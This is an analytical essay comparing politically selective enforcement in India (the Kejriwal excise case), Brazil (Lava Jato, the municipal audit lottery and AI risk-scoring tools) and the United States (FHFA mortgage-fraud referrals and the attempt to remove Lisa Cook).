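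The CBI opened its case on 19 August 2022, and the Directorate opened a laundering case three days later. The Directorate alleged that wholesalers received a guaranteed profit margin of 12% and passed half of it back to AAP ministers. The national auditor later estimated that the policy had cost the city about 20 billion rupees, but a loss alone does not prove bribery. Kejriwal's deputy, Manish Sisodia, spent 530 days in custody before the Supreme Court released him on bail.

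The Directorate arrested Kejriwal on 21 March 2024, weeks before a general election in which his party was allied with Congress. On 12 July the Supreme Court gave him interim bail in the laundering case and referred three questions about the need for arrest to a larger bench. He stayed in jail because the CBI had arrested him in its own case 16 days earlier. The court granted bail in that case on 13 September, after he had spent 156 days in custody. He resigned as chief minister within days, and the BJP won Delhi in February 2025. No one can say how much the prosecution contributed to that result.

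On 27 February 2026 a trial judge discharged Kejriwal, Sisodia and the other 21 accused, finding no basis for putting them on trial. In a 598-page order, he held that the prosecution relied on hearsay and that its case "stood discredited in its entirety". Lawyers for Kejriwal and Sisodia said that the CBI challenged the order within four hours, as Jha reports in *Arvind Kejriwal, Manish Sisodia move Delhi HC against CBI's challenge*.

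That challenge is still before the Delhi High Court. In October the court refused to hold a separate preliminary hearing on whether it was admissible (Thapliyal (2026), in *Excise Policy*). On 26 November the CBI's lawyer argued that the judge had ignored material evidence and conducted a "mini trial" when he should only have decided whether to frame charges. The New Indian Express' *Delhi excise case* (2026) lists the next hearing for 9 December. The laundering case also depends on the result, because a final discharge for the underlying offence would mean there were no proceeds of crime to launder. The newspaper Punjabi Jagran reported that the Directorate's 2024 plea against Kejriwal's bail was still on the court's list in August 2026.

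If the discharge stands, no court will have found any wrongdoing, so this was not selective accountability in the strict sense. But even without a conviction, a sitting chief minister spent most of the spring and summer of a national election year in jail, on charges that a judge later threw out.

### How the agency and the ruling party reply

The government told parliament that the Directorate acts on credible evidence regardless of political affiliation, and that several levels of courts can review its actions. The agency's director, Rahul Navin, said the money-laundering law was "largely ineffective" before 2014, according to ThePrint's *98% ED cases involving politicians filed against opposition leaders*. Stricter enforcement would explain why the number of cases rose, but it would not necessarily raise the opposition's share of them.

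Defenders of the agency also point out that politicians are a small part of its work. The 193 cases against politicians come to less than 4% of the 5,297 laundering cases that Factly counts since 2014, though the two figures cover slightly different periods and laws. This is a fair answer to the claim that the Directorate does little except harass the opposition, but not to the charge that it is selective about which politicians it pursues. The agency could bring thousands of honest cases against fraudulent companies and still bring a few dozen partisan ones against politicians.

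The BJP usually responds by focusing on whether the accused are guilty. The Free Press Journal's *National Herald Case* reports that after the Directorate charged the Gandhis, the former law minister Ravi Shankar Prasad said nobody had a "license to loot" and told Congress to answer the substance of the allegations. Congress should answer them, but that would not settle whether the Directorate chose the defendants for partisan reasons. The party has been surprisingly frank about defectors. Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman said in 2024 that the BJP "welcomes everybody", including people under investigation.

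### The Supreme Court

In 2023 a group of opposition parties asked the Supreme Court to intervene, accusing the government of using the agencies to "crush the entire opposition". The court refused to hear the petition, saying it could not lay down guidelines without the facts of individual cases.

Courts have good reasons for that rule, but it creates a difficulty much like the one in *Armstrong*. Kejriwal can show a judge that the evidence against him is thin, but he can't easily use his own case to show that the agencies didn't pursue a similar case against a defector. The parties that tried to present the whole pattern had no individual case to base it on.

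In August 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear petitions for a review of its 2022 verdict, which had upheld the Directorate's powers to arrest, search and attach property (The New Indian Express' *Supreme Court to hear review pleas against 2022 verdict upholding ED's powers* (2026)). A new bench of three judges will also re-examine the strict approach to bail (Hindustan Times' *A review of the rulebook* (2026)). The hearing is due in January (Deccan Chronicle's *SC To Hear Review Pleas Against ED Powers Under PMLA In January* (2026)). In September the court separately stressed the serious consequences of freezing people's property and asked the Directorate how long its attachments take to resolve (Hindustan Times' *‘3,000 cases in 180 days’* (2026)).

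Easier bail and faster review of property attachments would make an investigation less of a burden on everyone who faces one, although the Directorate would still decide whom to investigate. A stalled case would be a weaker threat, so a defector would have less to fear from returning to their old party.

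## Brazil's Lava Jato investigation and its audits by lottery

India's Enforcement Directorate is part of the national government, so critics know whom to blame when its choice of targets looks partisan. Brazil has tried two arrangements that take that choice away from the government. Prosecutors and judges with secure jobs chose the targets in the corruption investigation called Lava Jato ("car wash"), and a public lottery selected the municipalities in a programme of audits.

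### An investigation outside the government's control

Prosecutors and police officers in the southern city of Curitiba launched Lava Jato in March 2014, when Dilma Rousseff of the Workers' Party was president. Within months they uncovered a scheme at Petrobras, the state oil company. According to *Prosecutors, Voters and the Criminalization of Corruption in Latin America* (Gonzalez-Ocantos, Muñoz Chirinos and colleagues), Petrobras executives allegedly took bribes in exchange for contracts. Middlemen laundered the money and passed it to the executives' political bosses, who spent it on elections.

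Between 2014 and 2020, prosecutors and judges in Curitiba, Rio de Janeiro and São Paulo carried out 1,864 searches, arrested at least 546 suspects and convicted 219 defendants. The scandal implicated congressional leaders, former ministers and advisers from 28 parties. It contributed to Rousseff's removal from office in 2016.

A president could not easily have stopped the Lava Jato investigation. Brazil's federal prosecutors and judges get their posts through competitive exams, and they have lifetime tenure and protection against transfer. Presidents appoint the Supreme Court's judges and the prosecutor general, but the prosecutors in Curitiba did not owe their jobs to Rousseff, and they were investigating her party while it governed. The usual suspicion that those in office are using the law against their rivals therefore doesn't fit this case.

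The prosecutors still had wide discretion. They signed 278 leniency and plea agreements with people and companies, and each decision about whom to bargain with affected whom they could charge next. Gonzalez-Ocantos and colleagues describe such investigations as "crusades", in which small teams of prosecutors use aggressive tactics and unusual readings of the law. The researchers doubt that anyone could uncover corrupt networks like these without such methods. But the same methods let guilty politicians plausibly complain of "lawfare", the use of courts to weaken political opponents, and can also make more neutral observers doubt the investigation.

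### Lula's conviction and Moro's new job

The most important defendant was Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of the Workers' Party, who was Brazil's president from 2003 to 2010 and wanted to run again in 2018. Sergio Moro, a federal judge in Curitiba, convicted him in July 2017 in a case about an apartment in the seaside town of Guarujá. An appeals court upheld the conviction in January 2018, and Moro ordered Lula to prison in April. The conviction kept Lula out of the October election, which the far-right candidate Jair Bolsonaro won. Bolsonaro's party, which had won one seat in Congress in 2014, won 52.

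In November 2018 Moro gave up his lifetime post as a judge to join Bolsonaro's transition team, and he became justice minister when the new government took office. The judge who had removed Lula, a leading candidate, from the election had accepted a job from the winner, which made the claim of a political conspiracy much easier to believe. It does not prove that Moro convicted Lula to help Bolsonaro, who was still a long way from the presidency at the time of the conviction in July 2017.

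Moro could not have jailed Lula alone. Bertran, Vilaça and colleagues (2022), in *Neutralidade e viés judicial*, point out that the Supreme Court had changed its case law to let judges imprison defendants after a first appeal, before the defendants had exhausted their remaining appeals. The court changed its position again in November 2019, and Lula went free.

In March 2021 a Supreme Court judge, Edson Fachin, annulled the conviction because the Curitiba court had no jurisdiction over Lula's case. Later that month a panel of the court ruled that Moro had not been impartial, and the full court confirmed this in June by seven votes to four. The United Nations Human Rights Committee concluded in 2022 that the proceedings had violated Lula's right to a fair tribunal. These rulings did not acquit him but left the Guarujá case without a valid verdict, so, like Kejriwal's, it is not a clear example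 of selective accountability. Lula was free to run again and won the presidency in October 2022.

### The leaked messages

In 2019 the news site The Intercept published messages that almost certainly came from the phone of Deltan Dallagnol, who led the Curitiba prosecutors. Moro had been writing to him privately about pending cases. He suggested reversing the order of two planned rounds of searches and passed on the name of a possible witness. After a month without new filings he asked, "Hasn't it been a long time without an operation?"

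Global Anticorruption Blog's *Just How Damning Are the Lava Jato Leaks?*, written two days after the first stories, called this a shocking and inexcusable breach of judicial ethics. But its author thought the messages published by then had probably not compromised any trial. He disclosed that he was on friendly terms with Dallagnol, and later added that his thinking had evolved.

The messages matter for target selection even if every trial was fair. A judge who supplies leads and asks for more operations helps decide whom to investigate, and then judges the people who are caught.

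Other messages concerned the election. On 28 September 2018 a Supreme Court judge ruled that a journalist could interview Lula in prison. The prosecutors worried that the interview might help the Workers' Party candidate, Fernando Haddad, and discussed ways to stop it or reduce its effect. The first stories did not show that they acted on these ideas. According to the blog, readers also shouldn't infer the prosecutors' earlier motives from these messages. Prosecutors whom the Workers' Party had been attacking for two years might have wanted it to lose in 2018 even if they had no such feelings when they charged Lula in 2016. That is possible, but an outsider can't check such a motive.

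### Which parties the defendants belonged to

Bertran and colleagues looked for partisan bias across the whole operation. They searched the electoral authority's register of party members for the names of all 923 people whom prosecutors had charged in 203 criminal cases in the ordinary courts, and found 211 matches. Because many Brazilians share a name, they checked each match against biographical information online and confirmed 169. They also counted the people under investigation at the Supreme Court, which handles cases against sitting members of Congress and ministers.

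| Party, from largest membership to smallest | Defendants | Charges | People under Supreme Court investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDB | 35 | 117 | 26 |
| Workers' Party | 28 | 54 | 22 |
| PSDB | 25 | 31 | 17 |
| Progressistas | 18 | 26 | 6 |

Larger parties had more defendants, and Bertran and colleagues conclude that the operation as a whole was probably neutral. They argue that if prosecutors had been trying to destroy one party, the defendants would be unlikely to have come from all the parties in order of size.

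This is weaker evidence than it looks, because party membership is a poor substitute for the base rate. Most members of a party never deal with public contracts. The people in a position to take bribes at Petrobras were those with influence over the national government, which the Workers' Party had led since 2003. Neutral prosecutors might therefore have charged more members of that party than its size suggests, and fewer from the PSDB, which was in opposition. The table is consistent with neutrality and with some bias in either direction.

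Bertran and colleagues make an exception for Curitiba, where prosecutors brought 45 of the 54 charges against Workers' Party members (83%), although the party is the fourth largest in the surrounding state. Bertran and colleagues suggest that the bias the Supreme Court found in Lula's case might extend to other defendants from his party.

But Curitiba handled most of Lava Jato. It had 825 of the 1,503 defendants, or 55%, if each person is counted once for every case against them. At that rate, it would have had about 30 of the 54 charges against Workers' Party members, about 15 fewer than it did. Charges against MDB members also clustered in one city. Rio de Janeiro had 38% of all defendants but 80 of the 117 charges against MDB members, which is 68%, not the 57% that Bertran and colleagues report. Relative to each court's share of the operation, the MDB's charges were more concentrated in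 Rio than the Workers' Party's were in Curitiba.

The MDB's concentration has an innocent explanation. Sérgio Cabral, an MDB politician, had governed Rio state, and courts there convicted him in 23 cases. Lawyers close to Lava Jato told Bertran and colleagues that Curitiba had likewise specialised in Petrobras, rather than in the Workers' Party. That is plausible, but Brazilian courts normally try a crime where it took place, and Lula had no special connection with Curitiba. Prosecutors brought his case there by linking it to that of Alberto Youssef, who was accused of laundering bribes. Higher courts mostly accepted such links at the time. Fachin's ruling came after Lula had spent 19 months in prison.

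The choice of city mattered because it affected which judge would hear the case. Moro presided over the most important trials in Curitiba, and a prosecutor who can steer a case towards a particular judge can influence its outcome as well as the charge.

### Equal sentences and unequal charges

In *Antipolitical class bias in corruption sentencing*, Paniagua, Doria-Vilaça and Morucci (2024) studied what happened to defendants after prosecutors charged them. Their database covers all 3,154 Lava Jato cases, counted much more finely than the 203 criminal cases in the other study. They found no partisan logic in the sentences, but judges gave elected politicians longer prison terms and higher fines than other defendants, especially those from the private sector. They call this a bias against the political class.

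Some of that difference may be justified, since a politician who sells a contract betrays voters as well as breaking the law. Plea agreements could also explain it, if executives confessed earlier and more often than politicians. The difference is therefore evidence of bias only to the extent that the comparison accounts for these factors.

The two studies can both be right, because they measure different decisions. Bertran and colleagues looked at where prosecutors brought charges, and Paniagua and colleagues looked at how judges sentenced the people they convicted. Suppose two parties each have 20 guilty politicians. Prosecutors charge all 20 from one party and five from the other, and a judge sentences all 25 to six years. A study of sentences would find no partisan difference, even though prosecutors spared 15 guilty members of one party and none of the other.

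Equal sentences make it less likely that prosecutors brought weaker cases against Workers' Party members, since weaker cases should have led to lighter sentences, as in Gordon's study of American prosecutors. Prosecutors could still have been biased in this way if judges were harsher on the same party and cancelled out the difference.

Neither study can settle whether the case against Lula was politically motivated. An operation could treat 922 defendants impartially on average and still change the government through its treatment of one, which would barely affect the average. The Supreme Court examined Lula's case in detail and found that Moro was biased.

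A bias against politicians in general can also shift power, even if nobody plans it. If prosecutors discredit every established party at once, candidates outside those parties benefit, as Bolsonaro did in 2018.

### How the audit lottery worked

Lula's government had started a different kind of anti-corruption programme in 2003, its first year. Brazil's municipalities receive large sums from the national government for schools, clinics and sanitation, with little supervision of how mayors spend them. The Office of the Comptroller General, the national government's internal auditor, began choosing municipalities by lottery and examining how they used this money. It held the draws in public alongside the national lottery, and invited journalists, political parties and civic groups to watch.

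The first draw picked 26 municipalities, and later ones usually picked 50 or 60. State capitals and other large cities were mostly too big to be eligible. For each municipality drawn, the office collected records of recent federal transfers. It then sent 10 to 15 auditors for one or two weeks to check the accounts, inspect building works and talk to residents. Their reports went to prosecutors, the national audit court and the local council, and the office put a summary online. By February 2015 it had held 40 lotteries and audited 1,949 municipalities, some more than once.

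In one town in Bahia, auditors found that the government had paid a company with no construction experience R$5 million for about nine kilometres of road. Similar roads cost about R$1 million. The company had given the mayor and his family an apartment worth R$600,000.

### What voters did with the reports

The economists Ferraz and Finan used the lottery as an experiment in *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (2008). They studied 373 municipalities with first-term mayors who could run again in October 2004. The office published its reports on 205 of them before the election and on the other 168 afterwards. Because chance decided the order, the two groups should have been alike except that voters in the first had seen the auditors' findings.

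For each municipality, Ferraz and Finan counted the irregularities that involved rigged purchasing, diverted money or inflated bills. On average, an audit before the election made no clear difference to whether the mayor won again, because clean reports helped mayors and reports of corruption hurt them. When reports came out before the election, about 53% of mayors with no corruption violations won re-election, compared with about 20% of those with three. When reports came out after the election, the rate was near 40% for almost any number of violations, because voters didn't yet know about them.

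In the preferred estimate, publishing two violations before the vote lowered a mayor's chance of re-election by seven percentage points, and publishing three lowered it by almost 14. The effects were stronger in places with a local radio station, where a clean report raised the mayor's chances by 17 points. The estimates are fairly uncertain. The preferred one leaves out 11 municipalities with more than five violations, and the effect of each additional violation is significant only at the 10% level.

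Ferraz and Finan also tested whether politics influenced the audits after the lottery had chosen the municipalities. They checked whether well-connected mayors did better when the audit came before an election, since those mayors had more reason to want a favourable report. They found no evidence of this for the state governor's allies or for mayors from the president's party, the Workers' Party. But the test for the Workers' Party is weak. Only about 15 of the 373 mayors belonged to it, and the margin of error is about 1.7 violations in either direction, while the average municipality had 1.74. Auditors could have treated the president's mayors quite differently without the test detecting it.

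### Whether audits reduced corruption

In the later lotteries, some municipalities were drawn a second time. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, compared them with municipalities in the same lotteries that the office had never audited. Because the earlier audits were also assigned at random, a difference in corruption between the two groups could be attributed to the earlier audit.

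Auditors found about 8% less corruption in the municipalities they had visited before. Ordinary mismanagement, such as badly completed paperwork, did not fall. An audit also raised the chance of later legal action (a police operation against corruption or the conviction of a mayor) by about 20%. Because such action is rare, this was an increase of about half a percentage point. Avis and colleagues estimated from a model of mayors' and voters' decisions that fear of legal consequences explains 72% of the fall in corruption, with elections explaining a smaller share.

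Each audit also reduced corruption by about 7.5% in neighbouring municipalities that had a local AM radio station. Avis and colleagues found no evidence that mayors had simply learned to hide corruption better.

In *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, Ferrali and Kim report less encouraging results for the officials who work under the mayors. In the short run, they found improvement only in management practices, and only in highly corrupt municipalities. The audits were better at removing corrupt politicians than at changing the bureaucracy beneath them.

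### What a draw prevents

Every eligible municipality in a state had the same chance of being drawn in the lottery, whatever its mayor's party. If the draw was honest, a president could not add an opponent to the list or take an ally off it. The office also drew at random which government projects the auditors would examine. If auditors noticed clear evidence of corruption elsewhere, they had to ask headquarters for a new order before pursuing it. This made it harder to pick a mayor and then search for an offence, the practice Robert Jackson had warned about.

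Because nobody knows the result of a draw in advance, a minister also cannot warn a friendly mayor to get his accounts in order. Nor could mayors work out their odds. The average chance of selection in a single draw was 1.3%, but the office held between one and seven draws a year, depending on the budget. Over a mayor's term, the chance of an audit ranged from about 9% in the state of Minas Gerais to 26% in Rio de Janeiro. However, municipalities that the office had just audited were exempt from the next three draws, later raised to 12, so their mayors knew they would not be audited again for a while.

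Random selection also makes it possible to estimate the base rate of corruption. At least 73% of the municipalities in the 2004 study had a corrupt irregularity. Because nobody had chosen them on suspicion, that share is a fair estimate for all similar municipalities, at least for corruption that auditors can find. Someone could use the same reports to compare corruption rates between parties, then check whether later prosecutions matched those rates. No comparable estimate of the base rate exists for Indian politicians or Chinese officials.

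The lottery decided only whom to audit. Prosecutors and police still decided which reports to act on, although publishing the reports made favouritism harder to hide. The government also set the number of draws and could protect all mayors by holding fewer. The programme left out the largest cities, the states and the national government, where the most powerful politicians held office.

### From lottery to risk scores

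A lottery sends auditors to honest places as well as corrupt ones, and more than a quarter of the audits in the 2004 study may have found no corruption. By 2014, staff at the comptroller's office were building software meant to direct auditors to the places where they were most likely to find corruption. The office stopped relying purely on the lottery in 2015.

*Unfairness in AI Anti‑Corruption Tools* (Odilla, 2024) examines two tools from the comptroller's office and one from a group of congressional staff. Odilla interviewed officials between 2021 and 2023 and studied the tools' published designs, though the code is secret.

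| Tool | What it estimates | Records it learned from |
|---|---|---|
| MARA (2014–15) | The risk that a federal official is corrupt | Dismissals of officials for corruption |
| Risk Classification for Public Contracts (2015–16) | The risk that a supplier or contract involves fraud | Official sanctions against companies |
| Laranjômetro (2020) | The risk that a woman running for local council is a sham candidate | Votes and candidates' details from earlier elections |

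A civil servant developed MARA for a master's degree while working in an understaffed unit that did background checks before senior appointments. The software compares officials the government has dismissed for corruption with all the others and identifies characteristics that distinguish them, such as salary, type of post and company ownership. Its creator left out gender, age and education as too personal, but included political party membership. In the first version, current or past party membership was among the characteristics that pointed to a higher risk.

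The contracts tool applies the same idea to companies. In the data used to train it, sanctioned companies tended to be new, to have few employees and to have given more money to election campaigns. Other researchers tested the tool and found it was particularly likely to flag new companies whose owners had received welfare payments. Inspectors do look for poor people listed as owners of companies that someone else controls, but the software can't distinguish them from poor people who start honest businesses.

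Laranjômetro uses a model to detect sham candidates. Brazilian parties have to reserve at least 30% of their candidacies for each sex, and some register women who do not really campaign, to fill the quota or obtain public money. The model treated women who had received at most one vote as probable shams and flagged others like them. Its creators reported that it picked too many young, less educated and Black women, even though it had no data on race. They tried to correct this and gave journalists a list of 50 names. The journalists contacted 20 of the women and confirmed three as sham candidates. The creators also sent their findings to prosecutors, who used them for an inspection in 2020.

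### Accurate scores and long lists

The contracts tool flags 95.9% of sanctioned companies, and 79.4% of the companies it flags have been sanctioned. But its developer obtained the second figure from a sample with equal numbers of sanctioned and other companies, while the full data had only 723 sanctioned companies and 41,287 others.

The published figures imply that the tool also flags about a quarter of the companies with no sanction. If it did equally well on the full data, it would flag about 693 sanctioned companies and about 10,300 others. Only about 6% of the flagged companies would have been under sanction. Some of the rest might be guilty companies that nobody had caught, but the score can't show which.

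Inspectors could not examine 11,000 companies in depth, so someone would have to choose among them. The developer planned further criteria for this, but an unfair enforcer could apply them inconsistently, picking a rival's company from the list and citing its high score as the reason. He would not need to tamper with the software, because almost any choice from such a long list would look justified.

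An agency can make an audit lottery completely public without helping anyone avoid an audit. But if it published the details of its risk scoring, a corrupt supplier who learned that small, new companies attract attention could use a larger, older one. Brazilian agencies therefore keep those details confidential, which also prevents outsiders from checking whether the scores are fair.

MARA was especially hard to check. According to someone who helped build it, a few people in one directorate had access, and they used it only to make an initial selection. They discussed the results with whoever had asked for them, but left the scores out of written reports because readers might misunderstand them. This was probably well meant, but an official under investigation would have found no document showing that a score had played a part. Some of the office's staff told Odilla that the tool was not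 widely used, and others feared that colleagues were using it in secret. She could not establish whether it was still in use.

### How past punishment shapes a score

Both of the comptroller's tools learn from people and companies that the authorities have already punished. They treat everyone else as honest, including offenders who haven't been caught. MARA also treated officials as honest if they had received only a fine or suspension. Odilla concludes that MARA seems to predict the risk of being punished for corruption rather than the risk of being corrupt.

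Suppose two ministries each have 1,000 officials, of whom 100 are corrupt. The first has energetic internal investigators, who have caught 40 of its corrupt officials. The second has caught only ten. Software that learns from these records will rate an official in the first ministry as four times as risky, although the true risk is the same. If the government then sends 80% of its inspectors to the first ministry, they will probably catch about four times as many people there. The new cases will seem to confirm the score, and when the developers retrain the software on them, it will repeat the error.

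Brazil's records have this weakness. In earlier research, Odilla found that federal agencies differed greatly in how often they punished corruption, partly because civil servants have to investigate their own colleagues and many are reluctant to. MARA did not correct for these differences.

The same thing can happen with parties. If a government prosecutes its opponents and spares its allies, software trained on the results will learn to treat membership of the opposition as a warning sign. It will keep favouring the allies after that government loses power, even if the new inspectors are fair. MARA's developer considered using the name of an official's party and the length of their membership as inputs. Odilla could not determine whether the party's name remained in the finished model, and there is no evidence that MARA treated any party worse than another.

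Most of the developers Odilla interviewed were not very worried about bias, because people, not software, make the final decisions. But human reviewers cannot correct for people the software never flagged, because reviewers never see their files.

One of MARA's developers mentioned a partial remedy. Newer methods treat unpunished officials as unknown cases, so the software doesn't learn that they were all innocent. In their simplest form, however, these methods assume that the officials who were caught are typical of all the guilty, which is not true after selective enforcement.

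The audit lottery offers better training data. It chose municipalities at random, so the auditors' findings don't depend on whom an earlier enforcer wanted to punish. Software trained on those reports could still inherit the auditors' blind spots, and it would apply only to the kind of municipal spending they examined. If the government replaced the lottery entirely with the software's risk scores, there would be no new reports from randomly chosen municipalities, and the software would gradually be trained on audits that its own scores had selected.

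## US mortgage records and the referral of the president's opponents

Bill Pulte, a US housing regulator, oversees companies that hold the mortgage files of millions of people. In 2025 he accused four of President Trump's best-known opponents of mortgage fraud and sent each accusation to the Justice Department as a referral, a request that prosecutors investigate a named person. All four deny wrongdoing and no court has found any of them guilty, so these are not proven cases of selective accountability. Pulte has also linked the accusations to a crackdown that uses AI, which raises the question of whether software or a person chose the targets.

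### Why a mortgage form can become a criminal case

Mortgage applicants state whether they will live in the home, use it as a second home or rent it out. Lenders usually offer better terms on a primary residence, partly because people in financial trouble try hardest to keep the home they live in. A wrong answer is called an occupancy misstatement, and it is fraud only if the borrower knew it was false and gave it to influence the lender.

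The gain can be modest. On a 30-year loan of $400,000, an interest rate of 6.5% instead of 7% saves the borrower about $1,600 a year. A landlord who does this with 20 houses gains much more and leaves the lender with 20 loans that are riskier than they look.

The offence is hard to count because loan files don't record what borrowers intended. An investigator can search for people who declared two primary residences at about the same time, but some of them will have moved, divorced or signed a form that someone else filled in wrongly. The same search will miss a landlord who falsely declares just one house as a primary residence. A count of matching records could be too high or too low.

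A single false declaration is also an unattractive case for a prosecutor. The borrower is often still paying, the lender may not have complained, and the government has to prove what the borrower was thinking when he signed. Prosecutors have better reasons to pursue people who falsified many loans or never meant to repay, so they rarely bring a case over occupancy alone. An enforcer who does want to bring such cases can therefore choose among many potential targets. Even if only 2% of 5,000 prominent officials had signed a wrong declaration, that would be 100 people.

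### Pulte's posts

Pulte became director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) in March 2025. The agency regulates Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that buy or guarantee most American mortgages after other lenders have made the loans. They therefore hold detailed information about borrowers who have never dealt with them directly.

Shortly after taking office, Pulte appointed himself chairman of both companies' boards. Taylor and Prentice (2026), in *Trump appointee Bill Pulte’s housing agency obstructed watchdog, report says*, call this unprecedented. A regulator normally has to ask a company for its records, and the company can ask why. Pulte headed both the regulator and the companies, so an employee who thought a request improper would have been objecting to his own chairman.

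Pulte gained a third source of information in June 2026, when he also became acting director of national intelligence (Volkova, 2026, *Pulte's new intelligence role clouds FHFA agenda*). There is no evidence that he has used intelligence files to look for mortgage fraud, but the appointment gave one official authority over both the housing regulator and the country's intelligence agencies.

Pulte cannot charge anyone with a crime, but he can refer cases to the Justice Department, which decides whether to investigate or prosecute. *FHFA seeks power to sue for mortgage fraud* (Nunes, 2026) reports that in June 2026 his agency asked Congress for the power to file its own mortgage fraud lawsuits. Such lawsuits could not send anyone to prison, but they would let the agency take people to court without prosecutors' agreement.

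### The four referrals

In April 2025, Pulte first referred Letitia James, the New York attorney general who had sued Trump for fraud. He then referred Senator Adam Schiff, Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook and Congressman Eric Swalwell. By 17 November, the U.S. Senate's *Letter to GAO re FHFA Mortgage Fraud Investigations* (2025) had asked Congress's auditors to examine all four referrals.

| Person | Office when referred | What followed |
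|---|---|---|
| Letitia James | New York attorney general | Indicted in October 2025; a judge dismissed the case in November |
| Adam Schiff | US senator | No charge by December 2025 |
| Lisa Cook | Federal Reserve governor | No charge by December 2025; Trump's attempt to fire her continues |
| Eric Swalwell | Member of the House of Representatives | No charge by December 2025 |

Inman's *GAO Will Look Into Claims Pulte has Weaponized Fannie and Freddie* (2025) describes all four as prominent Democrats and reports that only James had been charged by then. Her indictment concerned a house in Virginia that prosecutors said she had financed as a second home but rented out. The judge dismissed it, along with Comey's first case, because Lindsey Halligan's appointment was invalid. In December 2025 two grand juries declined to indict James again.

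The dismissal did not settle whether James had lied on the form. Her lawyers called Pulte part of a "Trump-directed quartet" that had engaged in outrageous conduct to have her charged. The grand juries' refusals to indict her are better evidence that the case was weak, since grand juries hear only the prosecution's side and usually indict.

Trump could not fire any of the four at will. Voters elected James to state office in New York and Schiff and Swalwell to Congress, and the law protects Federal Reserve governors from dismissal without cause. An accusation of fraud is one of the few tools a president has against officials he cannot simply fire.

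### The attempt to remove Lisa Cook

Cook is one of seven governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, and one of the 12 people who vote on interest rates. Her term runs until 2038, and the president may remove her only "for cause". Trump had been demanding lower rates.

The Supreme Court recounted the events of August 2025 in *Trump v. Cook* (2026). On 20 August, Pulte posted online a letter to the attorney general, dated a week earlier. It said that Cook appeared to have falsified records in 2021 to get better loan terms, by claiming two homes as her principal residence at the same time. Less than 30 minutes later, Trump wrote that Cook "must resign, now!!!". He told reporters on 22 August that he would fire her if she didn't, and three days later he announced that he had.

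Trump fired Cook five days after Pulte accused her, before anyone had tested the accusation or given her a formal chance to answer it. Pulte had written only about what "appears" to have happened, and Trump wrote in his letter that Cook "may have" made false statements. The half hour between the two men's posts is less revealing. It does not prove that they coordinated, because Trump linked to a news article that was already online.

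Cook's lawyers say her mortgage paperwork contained an "inadvertent error" and that she described one of the properties as a vacation home in other documents, according to *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* (Rugaber, 2026). If the lender saw those documents, it would be harder to argue that she meant to deceive it. But a false declaration would still be false, and only the full loan files could show which document the lender relied on.

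Cook sued, and lower courts kept her in office while the case continued. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court voted five to four to let her stay for the time being, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors*. The government had argued that courts could not review the president's reasons at all, or that almost any concern about an official's conduct or integrity was sufficient cause for removal. Chief Justice John Roberts rejected both arguments.

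But the Court also rejected Cook's position that misconduct before she took office could never count. (She signed the mortgages before joining the board in 2022.) Roberts set what he called a "substantial threshold", which depends partly on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's job. He wrote that the main question for a court is whether the stated cause shows that the governor is unfit or is instead a way to install someone "more congenial".

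That question is close to the one that defendants in selective-prosecution cases struggle to get a judge to consider. Roberts also described how a threat can affect people whom nobody has accused, which here would include the other governors, who also have mortgages and tax returns. If any past misstep could serve as a pretext for removal, knowing this would weigh on a governor deciding "what to say and how to vote".

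The Court decided the case on a narrower ground. It held that before removing Cook, the president had to explain the evidence, give her some way to respond and set a deadline for the response. The justices didn't decide whether she had committed fraud, or whether the allegation, if true, would be reason enough to fire her.

On the same day, the Court made such accusations unnecessary to dismiss officials at many other agencies. *Supreme Court says Fed's Cook can keep her job for now* (Sherman, 2026) reports that the Court upheld Trump's decision to dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission without stating a cause. The reasoning extends to other agencies, but not to the Federal Reserve.

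### A hearing at the White House

The administration had resumed its effort to fire Cook by early August, according to Associated Press' *Trump administration moves ahead with efforts to fire Federal Reserve governor* (2026). On 9 October Trump set up a "committee of inquiry" to investigate her. He wrote in a memo that she "shall" attend a hearing at the White House on 5 November. The hearing would be closed to the public, but the committee would publish a transcript. Trump wrote that his duty to see the laws carried out included firing subordinates who could not be trusted to tell the truth.

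The Federal Reserve had raised interest rates in September, against Trump's wishes. He and some of his advisers blamed the rate-setting committee, on which Cook votes. The increase might have added to his reasons for the inquiry, but the administration had already renewed its effort in August, and the Supreme Court had told the president that he needed to hold some kind of hearing. The increase also shows the limits of controlling appointments, since Trump himself had chosen the board's chairman, Kevin Warsh.

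Cook's lawyers called the committee "demonstrably biased" but did not rule out her appearing (PBS News' *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up*, 2026). The dispute continued past the planned hearing date. On 6 November, with the hearing still ahead, the two sides asked a federal judge to pause the lawsuit (Raw Story's *Trump sics ‘committee of inquiry’ on Lisa Cook*, 2026). By mid-November, one of her lawyers was saying she had "no legal obligation" to attend and would not take part unless the White House changed the process (CBS News' *Fed's Lisa Cook won't participate in White House hearing without changes*).

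A hearing could fix the legal defect that saved Cook's job, but it would not change who accused her or why. The president chose to act on the accusation, set up the body that would hear her answer, and would make the final decision. Courts could still review the result, and they would then have to decide whether a disputed form from 2021 makes someone unfit to set interest rates.

Her lawyers also said in August 2026 that Trump and a third of his cabinet had reportedly made similar errors. If the facts really are similar, a court would want to see this comparison, because the president has not tried to dismiss those cabinet members. But the reports alone don't establish that the facts are similar. A cabinet member who told the lender the truth in another document, or who moved out two years after buying, would not be in the same position as someone who had meant to deceive.

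This comparison would be much easier to make than the ones missing from the Indian and Chinese cases. Mortgage applications use standard forms, so an independent auditor could check the occupancy declarations of senior officials from both parties in the same way, count the doubtful declarations in each party without publishing names, and compare the totals with the referrals.

### Whether the software found them

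On 28 May 2025, Fannie Mae, which owns or guarantees about a quarter of the country's single-family mortgages, announced an AI-powered Crime Detection Unit in partnership with Palantir, a data-analysis company. The software searches for unusual transactions and behaviour, and people can start an investigation based on what it finds. Fannie Mae (2025) said the software would examine "millions of datasets" for patterns that nobody could detect before, and would save the housing market millions of dollars in future losses. The announcement named no suspects. In it, Pulte, speaking as Fannie Mae's chairman, said that "no one is above the law".

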